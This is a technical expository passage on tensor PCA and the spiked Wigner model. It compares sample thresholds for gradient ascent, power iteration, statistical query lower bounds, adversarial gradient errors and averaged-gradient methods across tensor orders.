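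As long as the overlap is small, each step multiplies it by about √(n/d). The growth stops when the signal is much longer than the noise. If n is below d, this factor is less than 1, and the overlap does not grow at all. (The exact transition, at n = d/2, reflects the ignored factor of √2.)

Random noise also helps gradient ascent leave the equator. If the starting point lies exactly on the equator, gradient ascent without noise would stay there forever. With noise, the first gradient consists of g alone. Because g points in a random direction, the new vector typically has an overlap of about 0.032 after one extra step.

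*Mixing times of Langevin dynamics for spiked matrix models* (Gheissari, Grant and Yu, 2026) proves a related result for Langevin dynamics, which has even more randomness because it continually adds fresh noise as it follows the gradient. The paper studies sample sizes proportional to d, where earlier results on this method did not apply. If the added noise is weak enough and n > 8d, the dynamics leaves the equator and reaches a constant overlap in a time of order log d.

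The proof tracks the overlap with the leading eigenvector and shows that the average push on this overlap is proportional to its size and points away from zero. Random disturbances start the growth even when the overlap is zero. The other eigenvectors are also critical points, but they do not slow the escape further.

Two older approaches miss this fast escape. One describes the dynamics over a fixed length of time in the limit of large d. Zero overlap is a fixed point of these limiting dynamics, so gradient ascent appears never to leave it. The escape takes a time that grows with log d, which exceeds any fixed length of time when d is large enough. Researchers using this approach therefore have to assume a warm start, a starting vector that already has a substantial overlap with v₀.

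The other approach bounds the worst-case mixing time, which is how long the dynamics takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. That time is exponential in d, because a path that begins near v₀ has to cross the equator to reach −v₀. Estimation does not require this crossing, since v₀ and −v₀ are equally good answers.

### Reusing the same noise

The calculation of the successive overlaps assumed new noise at each step, but gradient ascent on a fixed data set uses the same matrix Z every time. After the first step, x depends on Z, so Zx may no longer point in a random direction. The noise might then gradually build up against v₀, as an adversary's errors would.

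We can write the starting vector in terms of the eigenvectors of A. With d = 1000 and n = 100,000, the leading eigenvalue is 1.005 and all others lie between about −0.14 and 0.14. The starting vector was random and independent of A, so its component along the leading eigenvector is about 0.032. This component stays near 0.032 when we multiply by A repeatedly without rescaling, while the other components together have length at most 0.14 after one step, 0.02 after two and 0.003 after three.

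After three steps, x lies almost entirely along the leading eigenvector, whose squared overlap with v₀ is 1 − d/(2n), or 0.995. Reusing the noise does not prevent success, since the argument only requires a starting point chosen independently of the data.

Ben Arous and colleagues impose a general version of this requirement on their starting points. If the data contained no signal, the noise must have no unusually strong tendency to move x towards or away from v₀ over the relevant time. Since the noise has no preferred direction, a start chosen without knowledge of v₀ should satisfy this condition.

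The eigenvalue argument works because the noise in T̄ is small in a particular sense, even though its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is larger than the signal's. The noise has d² entries of size 1/√n, so its Frobenius norm is d/√n, or about 3.2 in the example. The signal matrix has Frobenius norm 1.

But the noise matrix can stretch a vector by at most its operator norm, which for a random matrix is only about 2√(d/n), or 0.2. Symmetrising the matrix lowers this to 0.14. The norm is small because the noise, though large in total, is spread evenly over about a thousand directions.

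An adversary who answers queries about individual entries can align all the errors against v₀v₀ᵀ. The operator norm of the error matrix then equals its Frobenius norm, which can reach 3.2, and a norm of 1 is enough to cancel the signal. The adversary can cancel the signal as long as d/√n is at least 1, which again puts the threshold at n = d².

The same gap between the two norms appears in problems without a hidden vector. *On Mean Estimation for General Norms with Statistical Queries* (2019) studies how accurately an oracle must answer so that an algorithm can estimate the average of random d × d matrices. The required accuracy per query does not depend on d when the final error is measured in the Frobenius norm, but in the operator norm the answers must be about √d times more accurate, which corresponds to d times as many samples.

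Dudeja and Hsu compare statistical query algorithms with ordinary averaging for estimating the mean of a random matrix from samples. If each matrix has operator norm at most 1, averaging needs about log d samples to estimate the mean to within 0.1 in operator norm, while statistical query algorithms need about d. Barzilai and Shamir cite this problem and tensor PCA as cases where statistical query predictions are too pessimistic because they assume adversarial noise.

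### The number of steps

The squared overlap starts at about 1/d. If λ = √(2n/d) is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, each step multiplies the squared overlap by about λ² while it is small. It therefore takes about

log d / (2 log λ)

steps to reach a constant overlap. If n is a fixed multiple of d, this number is of order log d. If n grows like d^(1+δ) for some δ > 0, then λ² grows like d^δ and the number of steps is about 1/δ, however large d is.

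No method that uses A only to multiply vectors can do much better. *On the Gap Between Strict-Saddles and True Convexity* (Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht, 2017) considers algorithms that choose any vector x, receive the exact product Ax, and use all previous answers to choose the next vector. Each product is the gradient of the objective at x, up to a factor of 2. The algorithms may use randomness and have unlimited time between queries.

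When λ is large, the algorithm still provably needs on the order of log d / log λ queries, which matches power iteration up to a constant factor. The proof tracks how quickly the algorithm can gather information about the hidden vector v₀. Until it has made this many queries, any estimate is extremely unlikely to overlap substantially with v₀.

*Eigenvalue and Eigenvector Approximation for Random Matrices Using Low-Degree Polynomials* (Zhang, 2026) gives the exact constant for methods that start from a random vector and only multiply by A and combine the results with fixed weights. For fixed λ > 1, the threshold is log d / (2 log λ) steps, which matches the rough calculation. Far fewer steps give essentially no information about the leading eigenvector, while far more are enough to approximate it closely with the right weights.

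For d = 1000, the formula gives 1.3 steps when n = 100,000 and about 10 when n = 1000, where λ is √2. The best method combines each new product with the vector from the previous step. Plain power iteration can be slower by a constant factor, especially when n is close to d/2. Without any signal, no eigenvalue stands apart from the rest, and finding the leading eigenvector takes about d^(1/3) steps.

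So the saddle slows gradient ascent even when every gradient is exact. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast this with convex optimisation, where the number of gradient steps usually doesn't depend explicitly on the dimension. The number of extra steps is only logarithmic, whereas the same saddle raises the number of samples by a factor of d when an adversary controls the errors.

### What fails in the usual inference

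In the spiked Wigner model, the success of gradient ascent depends on both the size and the direction of the errors in the averages it computes from the data. The usual argument for applying statistical query bounds to gradient methods assumes that only the size matters. Its other assumption, that gradient methods use the data only through averages, is true of gradient ascent here.

A theorem about power iteration makes this precise. Hardt and Price (2013), in *The Noisy Power Method*, analyse a version in which someone adds an error vector after each multiplication. The errors may be adversarial and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The theorem covers several eigenvectors at once. *On the Second-order Convergence Properties of Random Search Methods* (2021) writes its conditions for a single one. If the matrix is v₀v₀ᵀ, whose leading eigenvalue exceeds all others by 1, and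 ε is the desired accuracy, it is enough that at every step

- the whole error has length at most ε/5;
- the component of the error along v₀ is at most δ/(5√d), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure.

Power iteration then succeeds from a random start in on the order of log d steps. The condition on the noise component along v₀ is much stricter, because that component must not overwhelm the initial overlap of about 1/√d. Hardt and Price note that noise with no preferred direction automatically has a component along any one direction that is about √d times smaller than its overall norm.

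Both sample sizes follow from these two conditions. If each step uses n fresh samples, the error has length √(d/n) and a component of about 1/√n along v₀. Each condition then holds once n exceeds a constant multiple of d, where the constant depends on ε and δ. If an adversary chooses the error's direction, the component along v₀ can be as large as √(d/n), and the second condition requires n to be at least 25d²/δ².

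For the same method, matrix and error length, an analysis that uses only the length of the error gives d² samples, while one that also uses its direction gives d. Using fresh samples at every step increases the total by a factor of only about log d. Hardt and Price apply their theorem in this way to streaming principal component analysis, where the algorithm uses each batch for one multiplication and then discards it.

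Premise 2 looked plausible because the usual proofs that a method works use only a bound on the error of each sample average. They don't use the fact that this error is unrelated to v₀.

### Why convex problems escape

In a convex problem, a point with a small gradient is already nearly optimal. An adversary who can cancel only small gradients can therefore stop the algorithm only at a nearly optimal point.

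Near the equator, the gradient is small even though the objective is almost as far from its maximum as it can be. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows this contrast with two functions of one variable. In the paper's setting, a network of computers jointly trains a model, and some of the computers may send false gradients. An adversary can therefore choose errors of size up to Δ in the gradients the algorithm receives.

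The convex function is (w − 1)². Gradient descent with these errors ends within a multiple of Δ of the minimum value, wherever it starts. The nonconvex function is (w² − 1)²/4, which is the unconstrained loss from above in one dimension. It has minima at 1 and −1 and zero slope at w = 0. When |w| is at most Δ, the slope is also at most Δ, so the adversary can report a slope of zero and the algorithm never moves. The loss then stays at least 9/64 above the minimum, however small Δ is.

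In one dimension this is a minor problem, because a random start in the interval from −r to r lands in the trap with probability Δ/r. In d dimensions, nearly every start is in the trap, because the adversary can trap gradient ascent at any point whose overlap is below √(d/n), and a random start has an overlap of only about 1/√d.

Restarting the algorithm many times can work for small d. With d = 1000 and n = 100,000, the trap extends to an overlap of 0.1, and about one random start in six hundred lies outside it. But this share falls roughly like e^(−d²/(2n)), so it soon becomes negligible when d grows faster than √n. Yin and colleagues instead add large random perturbations near suspected saddles and repeat this several times. Here a random perturbation has the same weakness as a random start, since only about 1/√d of its length lies along v₀. The lower bound implies that no other remedy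 with polynomially many queries works when n is smaller than d² by a factor of some power of d.

Away from the saddle, the spiked Wigner problem behaves much like a convex one. Chi and colleagues prove that the unconstrained loss is strongly convex near its minima. Without noise, the loss is strongly convex at every point within distance 1/15 of v₀, and gradient descent with a suitable step size shortens the distance to v₀ by at least 1/18 of its current value at each step.

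Adversarial errors do little harm well before x gets that close. Suppose a warm start has overlap 0.5, with d = 1000 and n = 100,000. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the signal in the gradient has length 0.5 and the error has length at most 0.1. Whatever direction the adversary chooses for the error, the overlap is at least 0.98 after one step and at least 0.99 after two. The extra factor of d in the lower bound therefore comes entirely from the start of the search.

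This also limits how far one can extend the positive results on convex optimisation. Feldman and colleagues based their statistical query versions of gradient methods on earlier work on inexact gradients, which shows that errors from different steps do not accumulate. Dudeja and Hsu point out that the spiked Wigner model rules out a similar theorem for non-convex problems in general, unless the theorem allows for additional samples. They regard the model as a benign non-convex problem, so the obstacle does not require a complicated landscape.

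### The theorem concerns the worst oracle

The lower bound is consistent with the success of gradient ascent. The theorem shows that every algorithm with polynomially many queries fails for some hidden vector and some permitted oracle, but an algorithm that fails with one oracle can still succeed with another. Gradient ascent on real samples corresponds to one particular oracle, which answers each query with the average over the data. This oracle's errors sometimes exceed the VSTAT limit, but only by a modest factor for the queries that matter here.

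The bound's proof relies on an oracle whose errors are unlike the noise in real data. With between d and d² samples, the oracle gives the answer it would give for an average hidden vector whenever the error limit allows, which removes all information about the actual v₀. The error needed to do this depends on v₀, so the oracle must be given v₀. Sampling noise is independent of v₀ and would cancel the signal only by coincidence. At n = 100,000 and d = 1000, the noise's component along v₀ would have to be ten times its typical size to cancel a typical starting signal.

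The bound of d² is therefore correct for the model in which Dudeja and Hsu proved it, and their matching algorithm shows that it cannot be improved by any power of d. It matters in practice when someone who knows or can estimate v₀ can tamper with the averages, as the dishonest computers in Yin and colleagues' setting might. It does not show that gradient ascent on independent samples needs d² matrices, because for k = 2 sampling errors cannot have the same effect as the adversary's errors.

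## Does the bound also exceed the cost of gradient methods on higher-order tensors?

For symmetric tensors of order k ≥ 3, the statistical query bound does not exceed the number of samples that gradient methods need. Plain gradient methods need about d^(k−1) samples, which grows by a factor of d with each additional index, while the bound grows by a factor of d only with every second one. The two agree at k = 3 and k = 4, and from k = 5 onwards the gradient methods need more samples. If the signal is a product of k different vectors, however, the bound exceeds the estimated number of samples for gradient ascent at every order, by the same factor of d as in the matrix case.

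### How the saddle flattens

Without noise, the objective is m^k. Moving from the equator towards v₀ by a small angle t raises it to about t^k. For t = 0.03, this is 0.0009 when k = 2 and 0.000027 when k = 3. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues (2017) point out in *The landscape of the spiked tensor model* that for k ≥ 3 both the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives vanish on the whole equator. Unlike in the matrix case, the curvature there therefore doesn't show the direction of v₀.

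Suppose we insert a unit vector x with overlap m into all slots of the averaged tensor but one. The result is

m^(k−1)·v₀ + g,

where each coordinate of g is Gaussian noise of size 1/√n. The gradient of the likelihood objective is a sum of k such vectors, one for each slot that we can leave free. Its signal part is therefore k·m^(k−1)·v₀, while the noise along v₀ grows only by a factor of about √k. These constants do not affect the powers of d, so we can ignore them.

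At a random start, m is about 1/√d and the signal has length d^(−(k−1)/2). The signal exceeds the noise along v₀ only when n is above d^(k−1). For k = 3 and d = 1000, the signal is 0.001, and it takes a million tensors to reduce the noise along v₀ to that size. The best known polynomial-time methods need about 31,600 tensors, and with that many the noise along v₀ is 0.0056, more than five times the signal.

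The table gives the corresponding numbers for three orders, with d = 1000.

| Order k | Signal at a random start | n at which random noise along v₀ is as large | n at which the largest adversarial error is as large | Best known polynomial-time methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1 million | 1 billion | 31,600 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1 million |

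The adversary's advantage is a factor of d in the number of samples at every tensor order k, so it can keep plain gradient ascent at its starting point until n reaches about d^k.

Power iteration rescales the vector m^(k−1)·v₀ + g to norm 1 and uses it as the next x. The noise has length √(d/n), so as long as it is longer than the signal, the signal multiplies the overlap by about

m^(k−2)·√(n/d)

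per step. For k = 2 this factor does not depend on m, and the overlap grows at a constant rate from the start. For k ≥ 3 the factor is smallest at the start. The overlap grows reliably only if it is already larger than

m* = (d/n)^(1/(2(k−2))),

which for k = 3 is √(d/n).

With d = 1000 and ten million tensors of order 3, m* is 0.01. A typical start has an overlap of 0.032, which rises to 0.10, 0.70 and 0.9998 over three steps. With 100,000 tensors, m* is 0.1. After one step from a typical start, the signal contributes about 0.01 to the overlap and the noise contributes about 0.03 with a random sign, so the new vector is hardly better than a random one. A warm start avoids this problem even with 31,600 tensors, where m* is 0.18. A vector with overlap 0.5 then reaches 0.98 in three steps.

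### How long the escape takes

If gradient ascent takes very small steps and there is no noise, the overlap follows the equation

dm/dt = k·m^(k−1)·(1 − m²).

For k = 2, the solution is that m/√(1 − m²) grows like e^(2t). Starting from 1/√d, the overlap reaches one half after a time of about ¼ log d. For k = 3, integrating the equation from m₀ to m gives

3t = 1/m₀ − 1/m + artanh(m) − artanh(m₀).

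At a random start, 1/m₀ is √d and is larger than all the other terms, so the time is about √d/3. For general k ≥ 3, the time is about d^((k−2)/2)/(k(k−2)).

With d = 1000, the overlap reaches one half after 1.5 units of time for k = 2, 10 for k = 3 and 125 for k = 4. With d = 1,000,000, these times are 3.2, 333 and 125,000. Nearly all of the time is spent leaving the equator. For k = 3 and d = 1000, the overlap takes 7.2 units to rise from 0.032 to 0.1, but only 0.7 to rise from 0.5 to 0.95.

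We can convert these times into sample sizes for online stochastic gradient ascent, which uses each tensor for one step and then discards it. With a step size of δ/d, an escape time of t takes T = td/δ steps. Each step also adds an independent error of size about δ/d along v₀, and after T steps these errors add up to about δ√T/d. They must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d, so δ can be at most √(d/T). Substituting this value gives

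T = d·t².

For k ≥ 3, t is of order d^((k−2)/2) and the number of samples is again about d^(k−1). For k = 2, t is of order log d and the number of samples is about d(log d)². A larger δ would speed up the escape, but repeatedly rescaling x to norm 1 would then shrink the overlap faster than the signal increases it.

### Proofs that d^(k−1) samples are enough

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) turned this estimate into a theorem. For k ≥ 3, the online method succeeds once n is somewhat larger than d^(k−1)(log d)². For k = 2, the threshold lies between d log d and d(log d)². The theorem requires the noise only to have independent entries with mean zero and a finite sixth moment, so the noise need not be Gaussian.

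The analysis assumes a start with positive overlap. This loses no generality when k is even. When k is odd, a start with negative overlap first drifts back to the equator. Once the overlap reaches a positive constant, a number of samples proportional to d is enough to bring it close to 1, for any k. For k = 3 and d = 1000, the search near the equator uses on the order of a million tensors, and the rest of the ascent uses only thousands.

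Reusing the same data at every step does not change the exponent. In *Algorithmic Thresholds for Tensor PCA*, Ben Arous and colleagues showed that gradient ascent and Langevin dynamics at any fixed temperature go from a random start with positive overlap to an overlap close to 1 if n exceeds d^(k−1) by a factor of any fixed positive power of d.

Their proof requires that the noise not push x unusually strongly along v₀. They split this requirement into a series of conditions on the size of the push at the start, on how fast it changes, and so on. If a starting point satisfies the first ℓ conditions, the theorem requires n to exceed d^(k−1+1/ℓ). A uniformly random start satisfies a limiting form of the whole series, which lowers the threshold for n to d^(k−1).

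With ℓ = 1, the theorem assumes only that the initial overlap is of order 1/√d, so it covers starting points chosen with knowledge of the noise. It then requires d^k samples, the same number that gradient ascent needs when an adversary chooses the gradient errors.

The same two exponents appear in results on power iteration. Montanari and Richard proved in 2014 that it succeeds with about d^k samples, but predicted from a heuristic argument that d^(k−1) would be enough. Huang, Huang and colleagues confirmed the prediction up to arbitrarily small powers of d in *Power Iteration for Tensor PCA* (2020). They showed that if the starting overlap is well above m*, a fixed number of steps is enough, and the final overlap is about 1 − d/(2n) at every tensor order. If it is well below m*, the output behaves like a random Gaussian vector.

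Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Sharp Analysis of Power Iteration for Tensor PCA*, analyzed power iteration over a number of steps that may grow with d. When n is a constant multiple of d^(k−1), the method needs close to log log d steps, with both logarithms to base k − 1. For k = 3 and d = 1000, that is about 3.3 steps. The matrix case needs on the order of log d steps. Higher-order tensors are faster once the overlap starts to grow, because the growth factor increases at every step.

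Wu and Zhou also found that power iteration can succeed with slightly fewer samples than predicted. Below the threshold, each step produces something close to a fresh random vector. If the method runs long enough, one of these vectors will by chance have an overlap above m*, and the signal then dominates the later steps. For k = 3, their upper bound on the waiting time is roughly e^(d²/(2n)) steps, or about 150 for d = 1000 and n = 100,000.

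This number of steps is polynomial in d only if n is not much smaller than d^(k−1)/(log d)^(k−2), so the saving is limited to a power of log d. For smaller n, Wu and Zhou conjecture that the waiting time grows faster than any polynomial, but their proof method covers only polynomially many steps.

They also suggest a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing v₀ or the signal strength. Before the escape, successive vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the method can stop soon after two successive vectors have an overlap of at least one half.

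### What is known about failure below d^(k−1)

The proofs of failure cover fewer cases than the proofs of success. For power iteration, Huang and colleagues prove failure only within a fixed number of steps. For the online method, Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the overlap stays near zero when n is far below d^(k−1), provided that δ is at most of order √(d/n). If δ only has to stay bounded as d grows, their argument proves failure up to about d^(k/2) samples. For k = 3 and d = 1000, failure with larger step sizes is therefore unproven between about 31,600 and a million tensors.

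For Langevin dynamics, the obstacle is a free energy well. The random motion in this method pulls x towards the equator, where almost all of the sphere's surface lies. Without the noise tensor, and for small m, the overlap in the scaling of Ben Arous and colleagues follows

dm/dt = βk√(n/d)·m^(k−1) − m,

where β is the inverse temperature. The pull towards the equator is proportional to m, while the signal is proportional to m^(k−1). For k = 3, the pull is stronger whenever m is below √(d/n)/(3β), which has the same order of magnitude as m*.

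The dynamics can leave this region only by moving against the pull by chance. The time this takes grows exponentially with the depth of the well, which measures how much less likely an overlap at the well's edge is than one near zero. In this noise-free calculation for k = 3, the depth is d²/(54β²n), so the well disappears when n exceeds d².

At n = d^(3/2) and β = 1, the well's depth is √d/54. With d = 1000 the depth is 0.6, which hardly slows the dynamics. With d = 1,000,000 it is 18.5, and leaving the well takes on the order of e^18.5, or about a hundred million, units of time. Up to constants, this escape time has the same form as the waiting time for power iteration, since both methods need a rare fluctuation to carry the overlap past m*.

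Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the well remains when the noise tensor is present. If n is below d^(k−1) by a fixed power of d, Langevin dynamics at a fixed positive temperature needs time exponential in some power of d. But the theorem assumes a starting distribution that gives more weight to points where the noise alone makes the objective large. This distribution is close to uniform at high temperatures, and Ben Arous and colleagues conjectured that a uniformly random start fails too. Das and Schramm still described this as a conjecture in October 2026. The theorem also does not cover gradient ascent, which corresponds to zero temperature.

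No such theorem can hold for every starting point near the equator. Even when n is only a large constant times d, Langevin dynamics finds the signal quickly from some points with an overlap of order 1/√d, because the noise there happens to push towards v₀. A random start is very unlikely to be one of these points.

### Spurious maxima near the equator

Another explanation for the threshold is that gradient methods get stuck in local maxima created by the noise. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues calculated the expected number of local maxima at each overlap and found that it is exponential in d near the equator. When the signal is strong enough, all local maxima lie either close to v₀ (or −v₀, for even k) or in a band around the equator whose width is of order m*. A random start lies outside this band only if n is at least of order d^(k−1).

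Converted to samples, their formula also shows that good maxima first become possible at n = 4d/3 for k = 3, with an overlap of 0.71. For d = 1000 this is about 1,300 tensors, several hundred times fewer than gradient ascent needs to find such a maximum from a random start.

Ben Arous and colleagues describe the link between these counts and the behaviour of algorithms as heuristic. The expected number of maxima can be much larger than the typical number if a few rare tensors have very many. The theorem also keeps n/d fixed as d grows, whereas the threshold concerns much larger n.

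*Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models* (Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues, 2018) later used a technique from statistical physics to extend the counting method to typical landscapes. *Sharp complexity asymptotics and topological trivialization for the (p,k) spiked tensor model* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Li, 2021) showed that with a strong enough signal, the average number of critical points with nearly optimal values stays bounded as d grows. The exponentially many other critical points have clearly worse values.

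The paper on Langevin dynamics attributes the threshold to the weak signal at the equator rather than to spurious maxima. The free energy well appears at the same sample size even without the noise tensor, when there are no spurious maxima, which supports this view. The distinction matters for algorithm design because, if the signal is merely weak at each point, an algorithm might strengthen it by combining information from many points, even if the landscape has many spurious maxima.

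Both kinds of evidence concern methods that update a single vector. *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (Ding, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient method that updates a matrix and needs fewer than d^(k−1) samples.

### The comparison for symmetric tensors

The next table compares the number of samples for each tensor order, ignoring logarithmic factors. The comparison is calculated from the theorems above and those of Dudeja and Hsu. The column for adversarial errors comes from the gradient calculation at a random start.

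| Order k | Statistical query estimation | Plain gradient methods | Gradient ascent with adversarial errors | Best known polynomial-time methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d² | d | d² | d |
| 3 | d² | d² | d³ | d^(3/2) |
| 4 | d³ | d³ | d⁴ | d² |
| 5 | d³ | d⁴ | d⁵ | d^(5/2) |
| 6 | d⁴ | d⁵ | d⁶ | d³ |

The matrix case is the only one in which the statistical query bound exceeds the number of samples that plain gradient methods need. For k = 5 and d = 1000, the bound is a billion samples, while plain gradient methods need about a trillion. The bound is lower because it describes the best possible statistical query algorithm, which for k ≥ 3 is not gradient ascent.

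Statistical query algorithms can do better because they can query the partial trace. For k = 3, inserting a unit vector x into two of the three slots gives m²·v₀ plus noise of size 1/√n per coordinate, where m² is about 1/d for a random x. Adding the results for d mutually perpendicular unit vectors gives v₀ plus noise of size √(d/n) per coordinate, because the vectors' squared overlaps with v₀ sum to exactly 1. This increases the signal by a factor of d but the noise by a factor of only √d.

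This total is the partial trace, whichever perpendicular vectors one chooses. With a million real tensors and d = 1000, its overlap with v₀ is about 0.71, while one step of power iteration from a random start typically leaves the overlap below 0.1. A statistical query algorithm can query the partial trace directly, because the oracle limits the accuracy of the answers but not the choice of queries. Plain gradient ascent evaluates the tensor only at its current point, so it never computes the partial trace.

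Each pair of slots that the partial trace removes saves a factor of d compared with gradient ascent under adversarial errors. At k = 3 and k = 4 there is one such pair, and its saving cancels the factor of d that the adversary adds. The bound therefore agrees with plain gradient methods at these orders by coincidence.

### Fully asymmetric tensors

If the signal is a product v₁ ⊗ v₂ ⊗ … ⊗ v_k of k different vectors, the partial trace does not help, and statistical query algorithms need about d^k samples.

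Gradient ascent now moves k unit vectors x₁, …, x_k, one for each slot. Let m_j be the overlap of x_j with v_j. Inserting all of them except x₁ into the averaged tensor gives

m₂m₃⋯m_k·v₁ + g.

At a random start, the product of the k − 1 overlaps is typically of order d^(−(k−1)/2), as in the symmetric case. This product exceeds random noise along v₁ when n is above d^(k−1), and it exceeds an adversarial error of the same total length when n is above d^k. By this calculation, the statistical query bound overstates the number of samples gradient ascent needs by a factor of d at every order. For k = 3 and d = 1000, the bound is a billion tensors and the gradient calculation gives a million.

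The convergence theorems above assume a symmetric signal, so for k ≥ 3 they do not confirm that d^(k−1) samples are enough here. The claim that plain gradient ascent needs that many is better supported. Ding, Lin and Fang (2026), in *Mild Over-Parameterization Benefits Asymmetric Tensor PCA*, apply the lower bound from Dudeja and Hsu's later paper, which requires the product of memory, passes over the data and samples to be at least about d^k. Gradient ascent on k vectors stores about kd numbers, so with only a few passes it needs at least about d^(k−1) samples, in agreement with the gradient calculation. With K passes, the bound requires only about d^(k−1)/K samples, so it does not rule out success with fewer samples in a much longer run.

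## Can gradient methods match the best known polynomial-time algorithms?

Gradient methods can succeed with about d^(k/2) samples at every order k ≥ 3, the same power of d that the best known polynomial-time algorithms use. They have to combine gradients from many points of the sphere to do this, instead of following the gradient at one current vector. Two papers from the 2010s built such methods for tensor PCA. Since 2025, several papers have proved similar results for algorithms much closer to ordinary stochastic gradient ascent and Langevin dynamics.

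### Averaging the gradient over the sphere

Inserting a unit vector x that has overlap m with v₀ into all but one slot of the averaged tensor gives m^(k−1)·v₀ plus Gaussian noise of size 1/√n in each coordinate. When k is odd, m^(k−1) is never negative, so the signal points towards v₀ whether m is positive or negative. The noise at two points x and y has covariance ⟨x, y⟩^(k−1)/n per coordinate, which is close to zero for most pairs because random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Averaging over many random points therefore keeps the signal and cancels most of the noise.

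For k = 3 we can write the average down exactly. Over the sphere, the mean of x(i)x(j) is 1/d if i = j and 0 otherwise, so coordinate l of the averaged gradient is

(1/d) Σ_j T̄(j, j, l).

This is the partial trace divided by d. Its signal part is v₀/d, which has about the same length as the signal at a typical single point. Its noise has size 1/√(dn) per coordinate, √d times smaller than at a single point.

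For larger odd k, the mean of a product of k − 1 coordinates is zero unless the indices match in pairs. The averaged gradient is then a sum of partial traces, one for each way of pairing the k − 1 slots. Let s be the mean of m^(k−1) over the sphere:

s = 1·3·5⋯(k−2) / (d(d+2)⋯(d+k−3)).

The signal part of the average is s·v₀. Averaging the covariance over both x and y gives a noise variance of s/n per coordinate. As long as the noise is longer than the signal, the overlap of the averaged gradient with v₀ is about

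s/√(ds/n) = √(sn/d),

which is of order √(n/d^((k+1)/2)). With d^((k+1)/2) samples the overlap is a constant, and with d^(k/2) samples it is about d^(−1/4).

When k is even, the contributions from x and −x cancel, so the averaged gradient is zero apart from the effect of using finitely many points. The second derivative still contains the signal, because inserting x into all slots but two gives m^(k−2)·v₀v₀ᵀ plus a noise matrix, and m^(k−2) is never negative. If s₂ is the mean of m^(k−2), the averaged matrix is s₂·v₀v₀ᵀ plus noise of variance s₂/n per entry. Dividing by s₂ gives a spiked Wigner model with s₂n samples. Its leading eigenvector has constant overlap with v₀ once s₂n exceeds d/2 by a constant factor, which requires about d^(k/2) samples because s₂ is of order d^(−(k−2)/2).

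At a single random point, the same matrix has a signal of about the same size but much more noise. It behaves like a spiked Wigner model with only n/d^(k−2) samples. Its leading eigenvector is therefore useful only when n reaches about d^(k−1), the number of samples plain gradient methods need.

### Why an overlap of d^(−1/4) is enough

For even k the average already gives a constant overlap, and one further step of power iteration brings it close to 1. For odd k, the averaged gradient is only a warm start. Power iteration from a start with overlap m₀ makes progress when n is larger than about

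d / m₀^(2(k−2)).

From a random start, the initial overlap m₀ with the signal is 1/√d, and the gradient method needs d^(k−1) samples. From a start with m₀ = d^(−1/4), it needs d^(k/2). At every odd order k, producing such a start also takes d^(k/2) samples.

With k = 3, d = 1000 and 100,000 tensors, a random start fails, but the averaged gradient has an overlap of 0.30. If the noise at each step is fresh, two steps of power iteration raise this to 0.67 and then 0.98.

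In practice the warm start is computed from the same tensor that the later steps use, so it is not independent of the noise in those steps. Each method below therefore needs either new samples or a proof that this dependence does no harm.

### Early methods: smoothing and averaged gradients

Anandkumar, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Homotopy Analysis for Tensor PCA*, reached d^(3/2) samples for k = 3 by smoothing the objective. They replaced F(x) by its average over Gaussian displacements of x. With displacements of size t in each coordinate, the smoothed objective is

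F(x) + t²⟨z, x⟩,

where z is the sum of the three partial traces of T̄, one for each slot left free. When t is very large, the second term dominates and the best unit vector is z/‖z‖.

A homotopy method would start from this heavily smoothed objective, reduce t gradually, and follow the maximum. Anandkumar and colleagues argued that the intermediate steps are unnecessary. Assuming that certain noise vectors behave as if independent, they showed that the smoothed objective has a single maximum when t is well above a threshold. Below the threshold, it can have several maxima, one of which is close to v₀. Their algorithm therefore starts at z/‖z‖ and runs power iteration directly on the original objective.

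The algorithm splits the tensor into about log log d noisier copies by adding and subtracting artificial noise, as in Gaussian cloning. This makes the noise independent at each step, so the algorithm's guarantee doesn't have to assume independence. When n is at least d^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm reaches an overlap of 0.8 after about log log d steps. It runs in about d³ time, which is nearly linear in the number of tensor entries, and its working memory stores about d numbers besides the tensor.

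Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances*, proposed averaging gradients directly. Their method, averaged gradient descent, tracks a centre that starts at the origin. At each step it draws R random points on the sphere around this centre, computes the gradient at each, and moves the centre along the average gradient. As the centre approaches the sphere, the points get closer together. When it reaches the sphere, they coincide and the method becomes ordinary gradient descent. For even k, the first few steps use an eigenvector of the averaged second derivative instead.

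The number of points determines how much noise the average removes. By Biroli and colleagues' estimate, the method needs about

n = d^(k−1) / R^((k−2)/(k−1))

samples, until R reaches d^((k−1)/2) and further points stop helping. For k = 3 and d = 1000, a single point requires a million tensors, a hundred points require 100,000, and a thousand points require about 31,600.

This analysis is heuristic and assumes that gradient descent succeeds whenever it starts outside the band around the equator where spurious maxima are exponentially numerous. Biroli and colleagues tested the prediction for k = 3 in dimensions from 30 to 2000, using the exact average over infinitely many points. The signal strength at which the method began to succeed grew like d^(1/4), which corresponds to d^(3/2) samples.

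In the simulations, whether a run succeeded depended largely on the overlap when the centre reached the sphere. In the paper's units, runs usually succeeded when the product of this overlap and the signal strength exceeded about 0.33, although by the landscape calculation there could be exponentially many spurious maxima up to a product of 0.43. Biroli and colleagues suggest two explanations. The calculation gives only an upper bound on the typical number of maxima, and gradient descent can sometimes succeed even when spurious maxima exist.

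### A matrix in place of a vector

Ding and colleagues' 2025 method needs no separate averaging stage. For even k ≥ 4, it replaces the vector x by a matrix W with d rows and d columns, and the objective by

⟨T, W^⊗(k/2)⟩.

If W = xxᵀ, this is the usual objective, but W can be any matrix, and the method starts it at the identity. Each step computes a gradient from one new tensor and then discards the tensor. A normalising factor keeps the length of W from distorting the step sizes. The step size is constant at first and then halves at regular intervals. The final estimate is the leading eigenvector of W + Wᵀ.

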